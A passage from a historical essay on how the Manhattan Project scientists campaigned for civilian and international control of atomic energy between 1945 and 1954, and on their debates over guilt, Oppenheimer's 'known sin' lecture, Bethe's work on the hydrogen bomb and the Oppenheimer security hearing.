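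| Heaviest penalty for leaks | 30 years in prison | No more than the Espionage Act already allowed | Death |

The scientists won civilian control but largely lost on secrecy. The Act they welcomed as a success allowed heavier punishment for breaches of secrecy than the bill they had defeated.

Historians disagree about Oppenheimer's part in the campaign. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview*, Smith recalled that he joined the Los Alamos association after resigning as director and quietly advised the young men who ran the Washington office. Drueding thinks Smith is too kind to him, because Oppenheimer had also telephoned and telegraphed Los Alamos to calm opposition to the May-Johnson bill.

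### Conscience and free research

Garisto writes that many physicists thought the May-Johnson bill threatened their whole discipline, and they had good reason to. The strength of scientists' opposition was also more closely related to their experience of secrecy than to their part in making the weapon. According to Drueding, the strongest critics came from Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the Army had tightly restricted what scientists could tell one another. The Los Alamos scientists, who had designed the bombs, hesitated longest. Oppenheimer had insisted that they be free to talk among themselves, and many believed him when he said that public opposition would do harm. This is evidence against guilt as the main motive, but it is weak evidence because loyalty to Oppenheimer could also explain the hesitation at Los Alamos.

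But self-interest explains only part of what the scientists asked for. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge objected that a foreign scientist who read the bill would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". Drueding finds that the movement objected more to the bill's failure to mention international agreement than to its penalties. In February 1946 some scientists, including Rabi, proposed that the United States stop making bombs and bomb fuel as a sign of good faith. Szilard suggested that all nations give up atomic power for ten to fifteen years to make inspection easier. Someone mainly protecting the interests of nuclear physics would be unlikely to offer to give up its most promising peaceful use.

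The scientists also believed that free research would help to keep the peace, because a country would find it harder to develop a weapon in secret if scientists everywhere published and traveled freely. Scientists who believed this did not have to choose between conscience and professional interest, and it is probably impossible to tell which mattered more to them. Wilson spoke openly about both motives. He accepted that science would suffer while scientists worked on world affairs, and warned that bad political decisions could "destroy science as we know it" and, more importantly, humanity.

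### No secret, no defense, world control

The campaigners' slogan was that there was no secret, there was no defense, and there had to be world control. They set out the reasoning behind it in *One World or None*, a book of essays that the physicist Katharine Way of the Metallurgical Laboratory edited with Dexter Masters. It came out in March 1946, cost a dollar and sold nearly 100,000 copies.

"No secret" meant that other countries could repeat the work. In the book, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that any industrial nation, including the Soviet Union, could build a bomb in about six years, while Groves was talking of decades. It took the Soviet Union four years. Time reported that when Truman announced the Soviet bomb in 1949, the chemist Harold Urey told the press that "we were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right".

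The radar expert Louis Ridenour argued that a country might shoot down most of the attacking bombs and still suffer unbearable losses from the rest. An enemy might not even need aircraft or rockets. The physicist Edward Condon imagined bombs in filing cabinets and pianos. He recalled that when Congress asked Oppenheimer whether any instrument could detect a bomb in a closed crate, Oppenheimer answered that an inspector could use a screwdriver to open the crates one at a time.

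The demand for world control was different because it was a political conclusion, but the campaigners seldom made that distinction. Elmer Davis, who had run the wartime Office of War Information, found *One World or None* convincing when the scientists wrote about their own subject, but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". Compton wanted scientists to make clear that they gave their political opinions only as citizens.

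This criticism was partly right. Physicists had good grounds for predicting a Soviet bomb, but their training didn't help them predict whether Stalin would admit inspectors. Still, anyone judging a plan for world control had to know whether inspection could work, and the scientists had expert knowledge relevant to that question. They began studying it in November 1945.

### The use of fear

Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on separating uranium during the war, gave the campaign its best-known expression of fear. In *I'm a Frightened Man* (1946), he wrote that all the scientists he knew were "frightened for their lives and frightened for your life". Spencer-Bragg quoted these lines in a critical reply, *Are Scientists Inhuman?*, and reported that many people felt politicians and scientists had worked together in secret, brought everyone to the edge of destruction, and then told the public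 that it was responsible for preventing another war. The criticism was fair to the project as a whole but hard on the people who had tried to raise the alarm earlier and had run into secrecy rules.

Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, wrote only a few pages about that city in his chapter of *One World or None*. He spent the rest describing an atomic explosion over New York, because he thought American readers could not picture the streets of a Japanese city. A short film of the same title showed the dead as rings of crosses spreading over a map of Chicago.

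The campaigners were doubtless afraid, but they also deliberately used fear to persuade the public. They hired a publicist, Michael Amrine, and placed articles under the names of prominent scientists in *Collier's*, *Life* and other magazines. The tone of these articles is therefore weaker evidence of what a scientist felt than a private letter would be.

A frightened reader could also conclude that the United States needed more bombs. If other countries were going to get the bomb and there was no defense against it, the obvious protection was the threat of retaliation, unless international control could work. Franck and his colleagues had written in 1945 that without hope of an agreement, the country should build up its lead. In a November 1945 article in *Science*, Urey considered and rejected both seeking safety in a larger arsenal and handing the bombs to the United Nations. Melillo's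 *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* reports that he concluded only a world government with inspectors and its own armed force would be enough.

In July 1946 the United States began testing atomic bombs against a fleet of target ships at Bikini, in the Pacific. The President's commission concluded that there could be no security unless nations abolished war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had the same evidence, called for large-scale weapons research. Teller then argued in a "Challenge to Atomic Scientists" that if international control proved unattainable, he and his colleagues had a responsibility to keep the country ready for war. The tests also weakened public fear of the bomb. Only two of the 73 ships sank immediately, and many newspaper readers decided that the scientists had exaggerated.

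### The Emergency Committee and the public

Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946 to raise money for the campaign. Urey was vice-chairman, and Szilard, Bethe and Condon were among the first members. In his opening telegram, Einstein wrote of "we scientists who released this immense power", although he had never worked on the Manhattan Project. The telegram brought in nearly $100,000. In November the committee appealed for $1 million, about $10 million in today's money. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) quotes the committee's statement that scientists recognized an "inescapable responsibility to carry to our fellow citizens an understanding" of atomic energy and what it meant for society.

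The scientists admitted no wrongdoing in either text. Einstein's telegram based their responsibility on their having released atomic power, but did not blame them for it. The later statement came closer to expressing only a duty to inform the public, so a scientist who had done other work during the war could sign it comfortably.

Some of the bomb's makers nevertheless felt remorse. Samuel Allison, who directed a new nuclear institute at Chicago, said in Time's *Butterflies for Bombs?* that success had brought momentary elation, "but that feeling rapidly changed". Garisto quotes the historian Donald Strickland's judgment that the scientists reacted to the use of the bomb with elation, then with remorse, and felt a civic duty to educate the country. By his account, most had supported the bombings at first. Remorse may well have made the duty feel more urgent, but they could see the danger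 without it.

Most Americans approved of the bombing. Mian and colleagues cite polling from the days after Hiroshima that found more than 80 percent approval, and a poll by the American Institute of Public Opinion in October 1945 found 85 percent. Only 17 percent wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the United Nations Security Council. An open apology for Hiroshima would probably have lost the scientists more listeners than it gained, so their silence about guilt may have been partly tactical.

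In February 1946 William Higinbotham, the federation's chairman, asked the War Advertising Council for help. From late summer, radio announcers read the scientists' warnings on popular programs, including those of Bob Hope and *Amos 'n' Andy*. One announcer told listeners that ignorance of atomic energy was a keg of dynamite and that they were sitting on it. The advertisements urged people to read newspapers and form discussion groups, but did not explain how to help bring about international control. Melillo attributes this omission to disagreement among the scientists. A pamphlet would have explained more, but Melillo says there was too little money to produce one. The scientists had assumed that people who learned the facts would reach the same conclusion they had.

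### The failure of international control

For a few months the scientists had a plan they could support. In March 1946 a State Department board under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control everything from uranium mines to power plants. The board hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding contaminants that would make it useless in bombs. Many scientists doubted this would work, because a determined government could remove the contaminants. Even so, Higinbotham recalled that he and his colleagues "went out to ring doorbells" for the plan.

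When Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, Oppenheimer told Higinbotham, "We're lost." Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations, and his version looked plainly aimed at the Soviet Union. On June 19, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that all countries promise not to make or use atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

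In September a committee of scientists from the member nations, including the Soviet Union, agreed that they saw no technical barrier to effective control, but expressly left open whether it was politically possible. On December 30 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1947). A plan was useless without Soviet consent, and in the spring of 1948 the commission declared a deadlock.

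Melillo calls the advertising campaign a missed opportunity because public pressure might have pushed Truman to negotiate further. That seems too hopeful, since no number of letters to senators would have changed Gromyko's instructions. A less hostile American proposal might have had a better chance, but probably not a good one if Stalin was determined to have his own bomb.

### Why the campaign faded

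The campaign was weakening by the autumn of 1946, soon after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. This is roughly what we would expect if many members had mainly wanted the Army out of their laboratories. But the leaders kept working for international control, and in December they founded another association for public education. By March 1947 they had little hope, but they said so only in private because they feared harming the negotiations.

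The federation was also short of money. By September 1946 it owed $10,000, after spending about $23,000 in the first eight months of the year. The Emergency Committee could not fund the federation without losing its own tax exemption, because the federation lobbied Congress. The scientists no longer agreed on what to ask for. Some wanted full world government, others wanted patience with the United Nations, and Urey began to consider an alliance of nations against totalitarianism. The Emergency Committee stopped raising funds in 1948 because its members could not agree on a position, and it dissolved in 1951.

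Fear of communism also weakened the scientists' movement. During the House debate of July 1946, Representative J. Parnell Thomas cited the Oak Ridge scientists' support for world government as evidence of subversion. Higinbotham worried that such attacks would destroy the federation, and began to watch his colleagues for signs of communist sympathies. That same month the National Committee on Atomic Information fired its head, Daniel Melcher. Officially, it wanted someone better known, but Drueding, citing FBI documents, concludes that Melcher's colleagues doubted his loyalty. Thirteen of the fourteen staff members resigned. From 1947 scientists who had been active in the movement found it harder to get the security clearances they needed for their work. In 1948 Thomas's committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", with no evidence of disloyalty beyond his associations.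 By 1949 scientists in the movement were declining to comment on science policy, saying it was "outside their field of competence".

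## What the scientists said about guilt, and who rejected it

On November 25, 1947, the date given by Today in Science History, Oppenheimer told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the physicists had "known sin". These are his best-known words about guilt, and he said them when the campaign for international control had nearly failed. Many readers have taken them as a confession on behalf of everyone who built the bomb. A speech he had given two years earlier to the people who built it with him helps explain what he was confessing to.

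### Oppenheimer's farewell to Los Alamos

Oppenheimer spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on November 2, 1945, shortly after resigning as director of the laboratory, which has reprinted the speech as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He went through the reasons people had given for joining the project. They included fear of the enemy, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the argument that atomic weapons were possible in any case, so the world ought to know what they could do and deal with them while everyone was sick of war. He said he believed them all and thought he had given each at one time or another.

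But he said the basic reason they had built the bomb was that it was "an organic necessity". In his view, a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it, and so "cannot stop such a thing".

This would leave little room for guilt, since people don't usually blame themselves for what they could not have helped. It is also a poor account of what happened, since one scientist, Rabi, had turned down a senior post at Los Alamos and another, Rotblat, had left. Earlier in the same speech, Oppenheimer had said that the work involved no revolutionary ideas and that he didn't feel any of them had learned very much from it "in a deep sense". If so, the love of knowledge can explain why physicists studied fission in 1939, but it only weakly explains why they spent two years turning it into a weapon.

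He did insist that scientists take responsibility for the results. They had to be willing to accept the consequences of spreading knowledge, and he criticized two ways of avoiding them. One was to say that the real importance of atomic energy lay in its peaceful benefits. The other was to say that war had always been terrible and this was just another weapon. He wanted his audience to admit that they had helped to cause a very grave crisis, and he suggested four first steps:

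- The nations should treat any agreement as an interim one and reconsider it within a year or two.
- A joint commission should develop peaceful atomic energy, with powers that heads of state could not review.
- Governments should more or less force exchanges of scientists and students between countries.
- Nobody should make any bombs.

Oppenheimer came closest to regret when he talked about diplomacy. He thought the weeks right after the first use of the bomb had been the natural time for a clear statement of policy, and that there might be "tragedy" in having lost them. He mentioned Nagasaki once, to say how large an area a bomb could destroy, and said nothing about the people who had died there. He expressed responsibility without blame, fear of what would come next, and considerable concern for science, which he thought secrecy fundamentally threatened.

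Oppenheimer may have felt more than he said. According to Scientific American, someone heard him muttering "those poor little people" on his morning walk, the same week he was helping military commanders maximize the explosion's effect. He evidently pitied the victims before they died, but pity is different from guilt, and he went on with the work.

### What he meant by sin

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the MIT lecture in March 1948. Oppenheimer (1948), *Physics in the Contemporary World*, discusses sin in part of one paragraph and is mostly about the postwar boom in physics, the new particles, and whether the habits of scientists could be useful to anyone else.

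Oppenheimer began by comparing the bomb with radar. He thought most historians would agree that radar had done more to decide the war, but he doubted that working on it would have troubled physicists as deeply. The bomb troubled them more because its physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals", and because physicists had suggested it, supported it and in large measure achieved it. He added that atomic weapons, "as they were in fact used", had mercilessly shown the evil of modern war. He then said that in some crude sense "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose."

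The sentence is about knowledge as much as wrongdoing, and it recalls Adam and Eve, who lost their innocence by learning something they couldn't forget. Oppenheimer didn't say whether the sin was building the bomb, using it on cities, or being the kind of people who would do both. He hinted at criticism of the bombings with his phrase about how the weapons "were in fact used", but he didn't mention that he had sat on the panel that found no acceptable alternative to military use.

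In 1965, in an explanation Drueding quotes, he said he had meant the sin of pride: "We had the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man." He added that changing the course of history was not the natural business of a scientist. He was speaking eighteen years after the lecture, and may have made an ambiguous remark sound clearer than it was. But the explanation fits the rest of the lecture, in which he said that studying physics does not make philosopher-kings. It also fits what he told the Los Alamos scientists in 1945, that they had an interest in playing up the bomb because they had made it and "our pride is involved".

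Oppenheimer did not say in either text that he should have refused to build the bomb, that he should have left when Germany fell, or that he had given the government bad advice. We would expect these regrets from someone who felt guilt in the strict sense, and Robert Wilson did later say that he should have left when Germany fell. Oppenheimer spoke for "the physicists", which let him be solemn without being specific about himself.

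People who quote the lecture in support of political activism also tend to miss what comes afterwards. Oppenheimer said he would not argue against scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work, but that this responsibility was modest, had been ineffective and would remain so. He thought it did little more than tell the learned man to be "properly uncomfortable", and at worst scientists used it as a screen for meddling in subjects they knew nothing about. He said their true responsibility was to the integrity of their science, and that they also shared a duty to communicate what they had found. He had spent two years watching physicists lobby Congress and the United Nations, so some of this is probably disappointment.

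Time reported the lecture as a frank admission of science's "sense of guilt". Oppenheimer had spoken of a "troubled sense of responsibility", which he said was nowhere more acute, "and surely nowhere has it been more prolix", than among those who had worked on the bomb. The magazine replaced the joke about his long-winded colleagues with an ellipsis and left out the passage in which he called responsibility ineffective. People who read only this version had good reason to think he was apologizing.

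### Those who had seen the damage, or calculated it

Philip Morrison had as much cause for guilt as almost anyone at Los Alamos. He was responsible for designing the plutonium core used in the Trinity test, helped with final assembly on the island of Tinian, and reached Hiroshima 31 days after the bombing. On December 6, 1945, he told a Senate committee what he had found there.

Morrison's (1945) testimony in *Atomic Energy* is mostly a list of the damage. Of 300 registered doctors in the city, more than 260 could not help the injured. Twenty-six of about 33 modern fire stations were useless, and no hospital could keep the rain off its patients. He described people who crawled out of their wrecked houses almost unhurt and died two or three weeks later because radiation had destroyed their ability to make blood. He said that every nuclear physicist had studied this disease a little because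 it was a hazard of the profession, and that the bomb had made it epidemic.

Morrison used these facts to argue that "another war cannot be allowed". A city under ordinary attack could fight fires and treat the wounded, but the atomic bomb struck everything at once and left nobody to respond. He had watched hundreds of B-29 bombers take off from Tinian to burn Japanese cities. He pointed out that even the United States did not have enough people to build a thousand such bases, but it could send a thousand atomic bombs from one. He concluded that international control had to begin while atomic energy was still too new for great industries to depend on it.

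Morrison told the senators that he and his coworkers had spent a great deal of time making this bombing possible, but he did not apologize for it. In Eisenberg's 1982 profile, *Philip Morrison*, he recalled that he and many others had expected Japan to get a warning. He called the lack of an explicit one "a moral failure", blaming the United States rather than himself. But he also felt that the bomb had been needed to end the war, according to Time's *What the Physicist Saw*. He nevertheless spent much of his life arguing for disarmament, and wrote that the project scientists as a whole felt a "grave duty" both then and afterwards.

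Other scientists knew what the bomb would do before anyone used it. Robert Christy devised the implosion design tested at Trinity, known as the "Christy gadget", according to Caltech's *Robert F. Christy Oral History Interview*. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog discusses a memorandum that he and Hans Bethe wrote in December 1944 on the immediate effects of an atomic explosion, including quantitative estimates. Foresight matters for judging guilt because a person horrified by a result he did not foresee may have nothing to blame himself for. The senior people at Los Alamos could not claim they had not foreseen a destroyed city. If they did not feel guilty, it was usually because they thought the bomb was justified.

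Szilard took up the question of guilt in "My Trial as a War Criminal", a satire he published in 1949. In the story, the Soviet Union has won a third world war, and its officers arrest Szilard for helping to start the American bomb project and for contributing to the bombing of Hiroshima. He expects his wartime protests to be a good defense, but they prove disappointing. The story is partly a joke about victors' justice, since American leaders are tried under rules they had recently applied to Germans. But Szilard had warned his colleagues in July 1945 that people who fail to protest share in their country's guilt, and in the story he doubts whether even protesting clears a person. "My Trial as a War Criminal" addresses its author's own guilt more directly than any other early text, though the satirical form lets him avoid giving a verdict.

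### Vanity and irresponsibility

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the implosion bomb, supposedly answered Oppenheimer's talk of sin by saying, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The quotation site Quotewise attributes the line to him without a date, occasion or source, so it is safer to treat it as an anecdote than as his considered view.

The accusation is still plausible, because Oppenheimer's paragraph about sin claims that physicists suggested and largely achieved the bomb, and he had admitted that pride led them to exaggerate its importance. But a vain person can also be guilty, and since credit and blame both depend on how much someone contributed, anyone who accepts one has to be ready to hear about the other. The accusation also doesn't fit people who gained nothing by speaking, such as Wilson, who got no credit for admitting that he had never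 found a good reason for staying.

Von Neumann gave the young physicist Richard Feynman a more general reason not to feel guilty. According to Chalmers' *John von Neumann*, Feynman remembered him for the idea that a scientist does not have to be responsible for the whole world, and that "social irresponsibility might be a reasonable stance".

This is a sensible defense against limitless worry. Nobody can answer for every use of everything they have helped discover, and a physicist who tried would have no time for physics. But the campaigners of 1945 claimed a much narrower responsibility, which a person can accept while rejecting responsibility for the whole world. They thought they had to deal with the bomb, which they had built on purpose and understood better than almost anyone else.

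The idea did not completely protect Feynman himself from guilt. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said he had joined the project because of Germany and had acted immorally in never reconsidering once Germany was beaten. He was admitting guilt in the strict sense, more clearly than Oppenheimer did anywhere in his lecture. Yet Feynman had not become a campaigner for arms control.

### Bridgman's defense of scientific freedom

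The most serious objection came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer and won the 1946 Nobel Prize for his work in high-pressure physics. He gave his paper *Scientists and Social Responsibility* in Boston that December, and the *Bulletin* printed it in the same issue as Oppenheimer's lecture. *Time* quoted a shorter version of his opinion in 1948: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

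The quip is weaker than the paper, because the Manhattan Project built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, even if God put the facts about fission in nature. In the paper, Bridgman argued that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so scientists can accept no handicaps, and that society has no right to impose one by making them answer for what others do with their results. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) discusses two arguments that the philosopher Heather Douglas finds here. The first is that knowledge is worth having whatever the consequences, which hardly anyone would accept. The second is that knowledge is so valuable, and policing its consequences so burdensome, that everyone is better off if scientists do not have to do it.

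Douglas rejects the second argument as well. Everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent, and she sees no reason to exempt scientists from it. In practice, scientists don't exempt themselves either. Before the Trinity test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and nobody thought this was an illegitimate interruption of their research.

Jalloh defends Bridgman by narrowing his claim to say that scientists should consult only scientific values when they judge whether a result is true, but can take on whatever duties they like as individuals and citizens. On this reading, Bridgman was objecting to compulsion. Some commenters on his paper in the *Bulletin* similarly said that a scientist could weigh the consequences voluntarily or as a citizen.

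This version is much easier to accept, and it fits what Bridgman did. For Los Alamos, he had measured how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure, and his experiments contributed to the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. When he won the Nobel Prize, he played down his war work, telling reporters it had been about steel for armor. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the coming tests at Bikini, because he worried that scientists had not properly ruled out an explosion of the ocean itself. He was most troubled that the public might later learn scientists had taken the chance, and turn against science. The explosion troubled him less, since it "would not very much affect a world of dead men". In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war.

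So Bridgman did take on public responsibilities, on his own terms and partly to protect science. He denied that others had a right to demand this of him. But the atomic scientists of 1945 went to Washington voluntarily. His argument counts against a law making scientists liable for the uses of their discoveries, and perhaps against colleagues who scold each other, but it gives no reason to think the campaigners were wrong to feel obliged.

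Oppenheimer also agreed with Bridgman more than their reputations suggest. In the MIT lecture he praised Bridgman's account of scientific thinking, and his own statement that a scientist's true responsibility is to his science could have come from Bridgman's paper.

### The bomb as the end of the horrors

Most veterans who denied guilt gave a simpler reason. Fred Vaslow, a physical chemist on the project, told the Nuclear Museum that dropping the bomb was a horrible thing to do in a time of horrors. He listed the firebombing of Tokyo, the Nazis in Europe and the Japanese in Nanking, and said that "this bomb ended the horrors". He added that we can't know from history what might have happened otherwise.

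That last admission matters because the argument depends on a comparison with events that never took place. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two bombings, so even the sequence of events does not show which of them mattered most. And, as Morrison saw, an argument for using the bomb does not necessarily justify using it without an explicit warning.

But if Vaslow was right that the bomb saved more lives than it took, a scientist who had stayed at Los Alamos to end the war sooner would have good grounds for a clear conscience. That would not help Wilson or Feynman much, because they blamed themselves for failing to think when their reason for working disappeared, and a good result does not show that they had thought. Saving lives in that war also would not have reduced the danger of the next one, which was the subject of most of the campaign.

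### Dyson on enjoying the work

Freeman Dyson, a British-born physicist who had not worked on the bomb, interpreted Oppenheimer's word "sin" in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979). He thought that the desperate war against Hitler justified building the bomb. In his view, the physicists' sin was that they had the best time of their lives making a weapon of mass killing.

This explains why people who thought they had acted rightly could still feel stained, which the other accounts leave out. Teller, for one, worked because the problems interested him, and he plainly didn't think this was to his credit. But it is hard to see how enjoyment makes a justified act wrong. We don't usually think worse of a surgeon who loves a difficult operation. Enjoyment becomes a moral problem when it stops people from asking whether they should go on, and then the fault is the failure to ask. Los Alamos after May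 1945 fits this description quite well.

Eisenberg reports that Dyson described the spirit of Los Alamos as a shared ambition to do great science without jealousy, and that Morrison, who was there, answered that for him "it wasn't a question of science. It was one of victory." Two people in his group had died, and its members felt like soldiers at the front. But he meant victory over the Germans, and he kept working on the bomb for three months after they surrendered, so his answer is convincing for 1944 but less so for the summer of 1945.

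### How much guilt explains

Historians of the movement mostly treat guilt as a secondary motive. Donald Strickland, who describes a sequence of elation, remorse and civic duty, gives it the most influence. Drueding finds that the campaigners believed their knowledge and their work obliged them to act, a belief that combines the duty to inform with responsibility for results. Jessica Wang, in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), puts more weight on politics and treats the movement as part of the progressive left that anticommunism soon crushed. S. S. Schweber's *In the Shadow of the Bomb* compares Oppenheimer and Bethe, who had similar backgrounds but different characters and ambitions, and who each had to come to terms with having helped to make the bomb. If men with such similar backgrounds could respond so differently, building the bomb did not by itself determine what a scientist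 felt or did about it.

Jalloh writes that Oppenheimer's lines about sin represented the consensus among physicists at the time. Jalloh seems right that they felt responsible, but wrong that they felt they had sinned. On September 20, 1945, six weeks after Hiroshima, a Los Alamos colleague named Smith wrote privately to Bridgman that everyone there was pleased at the outcome, which had "undoubtedly shortened the war by many months". Smith expressed no regret, but said they were worried about the future use of "our monstrous child" and thought they had much to do to educate the public.

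The duty to inform is the motive best supported by the documents of 1945 to 1948. It appears in the founding statements, in private letters and even in Oppenheimer's otherwise discouraging lecture. Responsibility without blame is almost as well supported, and often can't be separated from the duty to inform, because the scientists' special knowledge came from having done the work. Fear of an arms race is nearly as common, and it predates both the bombings and any remorse over them. According to CERN Courier, it replaced the fear of a German bomb as the war turned in the Allies' favor. Professional interest in free research was strongest during the fight over domestic legislation. Some people did feel guilt, but most of the clear statements of it come from decades later, and the examples of Feynman and Teller show that it did not reliably lead to activism.

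The active scientists also seem to have been a small minority. Wilson claimed that nearly all of the bomb's scientific staff joined one of the new associations, but joining took little effort. So did signing a petition, such as one from an Oak Ridge laboratory that had more than a hundred names, according to Drueding. Morrison recalled that "scores" of people spoke and wrote in Washington on behalf of 3,000 scientists who were at the project laboratories or returning to the universities, which is a few in every hundred. Rotblat thought that even during the war the scientists with a social conscience had been a minority, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. All 3,000 had worked on the same bomb, and many presumably had the same regrets as the campaigners. The campaigners probably differed more in their youth, their politics, and their belief that Congress would listen than in their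 regret.

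## From public campaign to expert meetings, 1949 to 1963

By 1949 few of the campaigners still expected Congress to listen to them. After the Soviet atomic test that August, American officials began to consider building a hydrogen bomb in response. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and its power has no natural limit. The debate took place mostly in secret committees. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, was one of the few physicists who argued about the bomb in public, and within two years he was helping to build it.

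### Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced on January 31, 1950 that the United States would try to develop the hydrogen bomb. According to the historians Galison and Bernstein, scientists were divided over whether the country could in good conscience build a device it would probably use on civilians, or decline to build one given what Americans believed about Stalin. They also disagreed about whether scientists had an obligation to build it. Someone who felt responsible for the atomic bomb could answer these questions either way.

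Bethe (1950) began his article in the April issue of the *Bulletin* with the bomb's effects. He assumed an explosion a thousand times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of the power, so it would increase from one mile to ten. He estimated that the range of the heat flash grows with the square root, so it would increase about thirtyfold, making burns lethal at 20 miles or more. One bomb could destroy almost all of greater New York.

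Bethe thought the moral question mattered most. Supporters of the bomb said it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty, and he agreed. But he believed a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy liberty as well, because people struggling for food and shelter have little strength left for democracy, as postwar Germany had shown. He also argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mostly about methods, so winning by mass slaughter would defeat the purpose.

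He also found the military case weak. The United States had more large cities than the Soviet Union, many of them within reach of submarines, and ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The only valid reason he could find for building hydrogen bombs was to deter the Soviets from using theirs. On February 4, he and eleven other physicists had asked the government to pledge never to use the weapon first.

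Bethe claimed that Americans felt deeply that the atomic bombing of Japan had been a mistake. Polls in 1945 had shown the opposite, so he was probably describing his friends' views. Bethe himself doesn't seem to have been writing out of remorse over Hiroshima. In *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1995), he said that ending the war that way had been better for Japan as a nation, and that he and his colleagues had "thought it was our duty to make known this menace".

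Even that duty had limits in 1950. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body the scientists had fought for, ordered cuts to the article before *Scientific American* published it. The magazine stopped its presses and burned 3,000 copies, the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). The magazine's editors had not thought any of the deleted material was secret.

Bethe then joined the project. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), an account by two physicists who later worked with him, says he hoped to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible. This was a reasonable hope. Teller wanted to use a fission explosion to ignite one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and later in 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi showed that the fuel would not burn efficiently. But in the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam found a different design, which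 used radiation from the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Bethe assumed that Soviet physicists would find it too. He became head of the theoretical group for the new bomb and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953.

Wanting to prove a weapon impossible is a good reason to work on it only if one is prepared to leave when it turns out to be possible. Rotblat had left Los Alamos when his reason for being there disappeared, but Bethe found another reason to stay. In a later interview, Bethe said that the Korean War had changed his mind, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that he might still be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos.

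The replaceability excuse is the claim that one's contribution made no difference because somebody else would have made it. This is plausible for a junior physicist but much less so for Bethe, who was chosen to lead the theory. It also conflicts with his hope of being a force for disarmament, because someone who can influence policy by taking part can presumably also affect how soon a bomb is ready. Deterrence was the better argument, though Bethe had written in 1950 that atomic bombs could deter the Soviets from using a hydrogen bomb well enough.

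Bethe later had doubts about his work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 he wrote a classified history of the project to answer a book that gave Los Alamos no credit for it. He defended the laboratory's work but wrote that he still believed "the development of the H-bomb is a calamity", and that the government should first have explored an agreement with the Soviets. According to Garwin and Gottfried, the memoirs of the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov later showed that the Soviet authorities would never have considered such an agreement. Bethe regretted the decision to build the bomb more clearly than his own part in it. The nearest he came to self-reproach was saying that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". In 1995, at 88, he called on scientists in all countries to stop working on nuclear weapons.

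### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer had also opposed the hydrogen bomb, but in secret, as chairman of the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1953 the commission sent him a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned his past communist associations, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, signed the letter as the commission's general manager.

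A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, said he did not think anyone had delayed the hydrogen bomb. There had been no clear technical program when Truman made his decision, and new calculations soon undermined the optimism of 1949. Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission then upheld the result four to one, citing his character and associations.

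Those grounds complicate the lesson many physicists drew. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, and a government may reasonably care about that. But the government had known most of this for years and kept asking for his advice. Rabi told the board that if officials didn't want to consult Oppenheimer, they only had to stop consulting him. Scientists learned that confidential advice the government had asked for could be used as evidence against them years later.

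Scientists could still dissent from inside the government if their records were clean enough and they cooperated after losing the argument. Bethe had attacked the hydrogen bomb in print and then helped to build it. He kept his clearance, and in 1957 he became one of the first members of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee. Scientists who would not help with the bomb had to work from outside, with whatever facts governments had let slip.

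### What the ash from Bravo showed

Joseph Rotblat worked this way in London, studying the biological effects of radiation at a hospital medical school. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons, about two and a half times the expected yield. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom later died.

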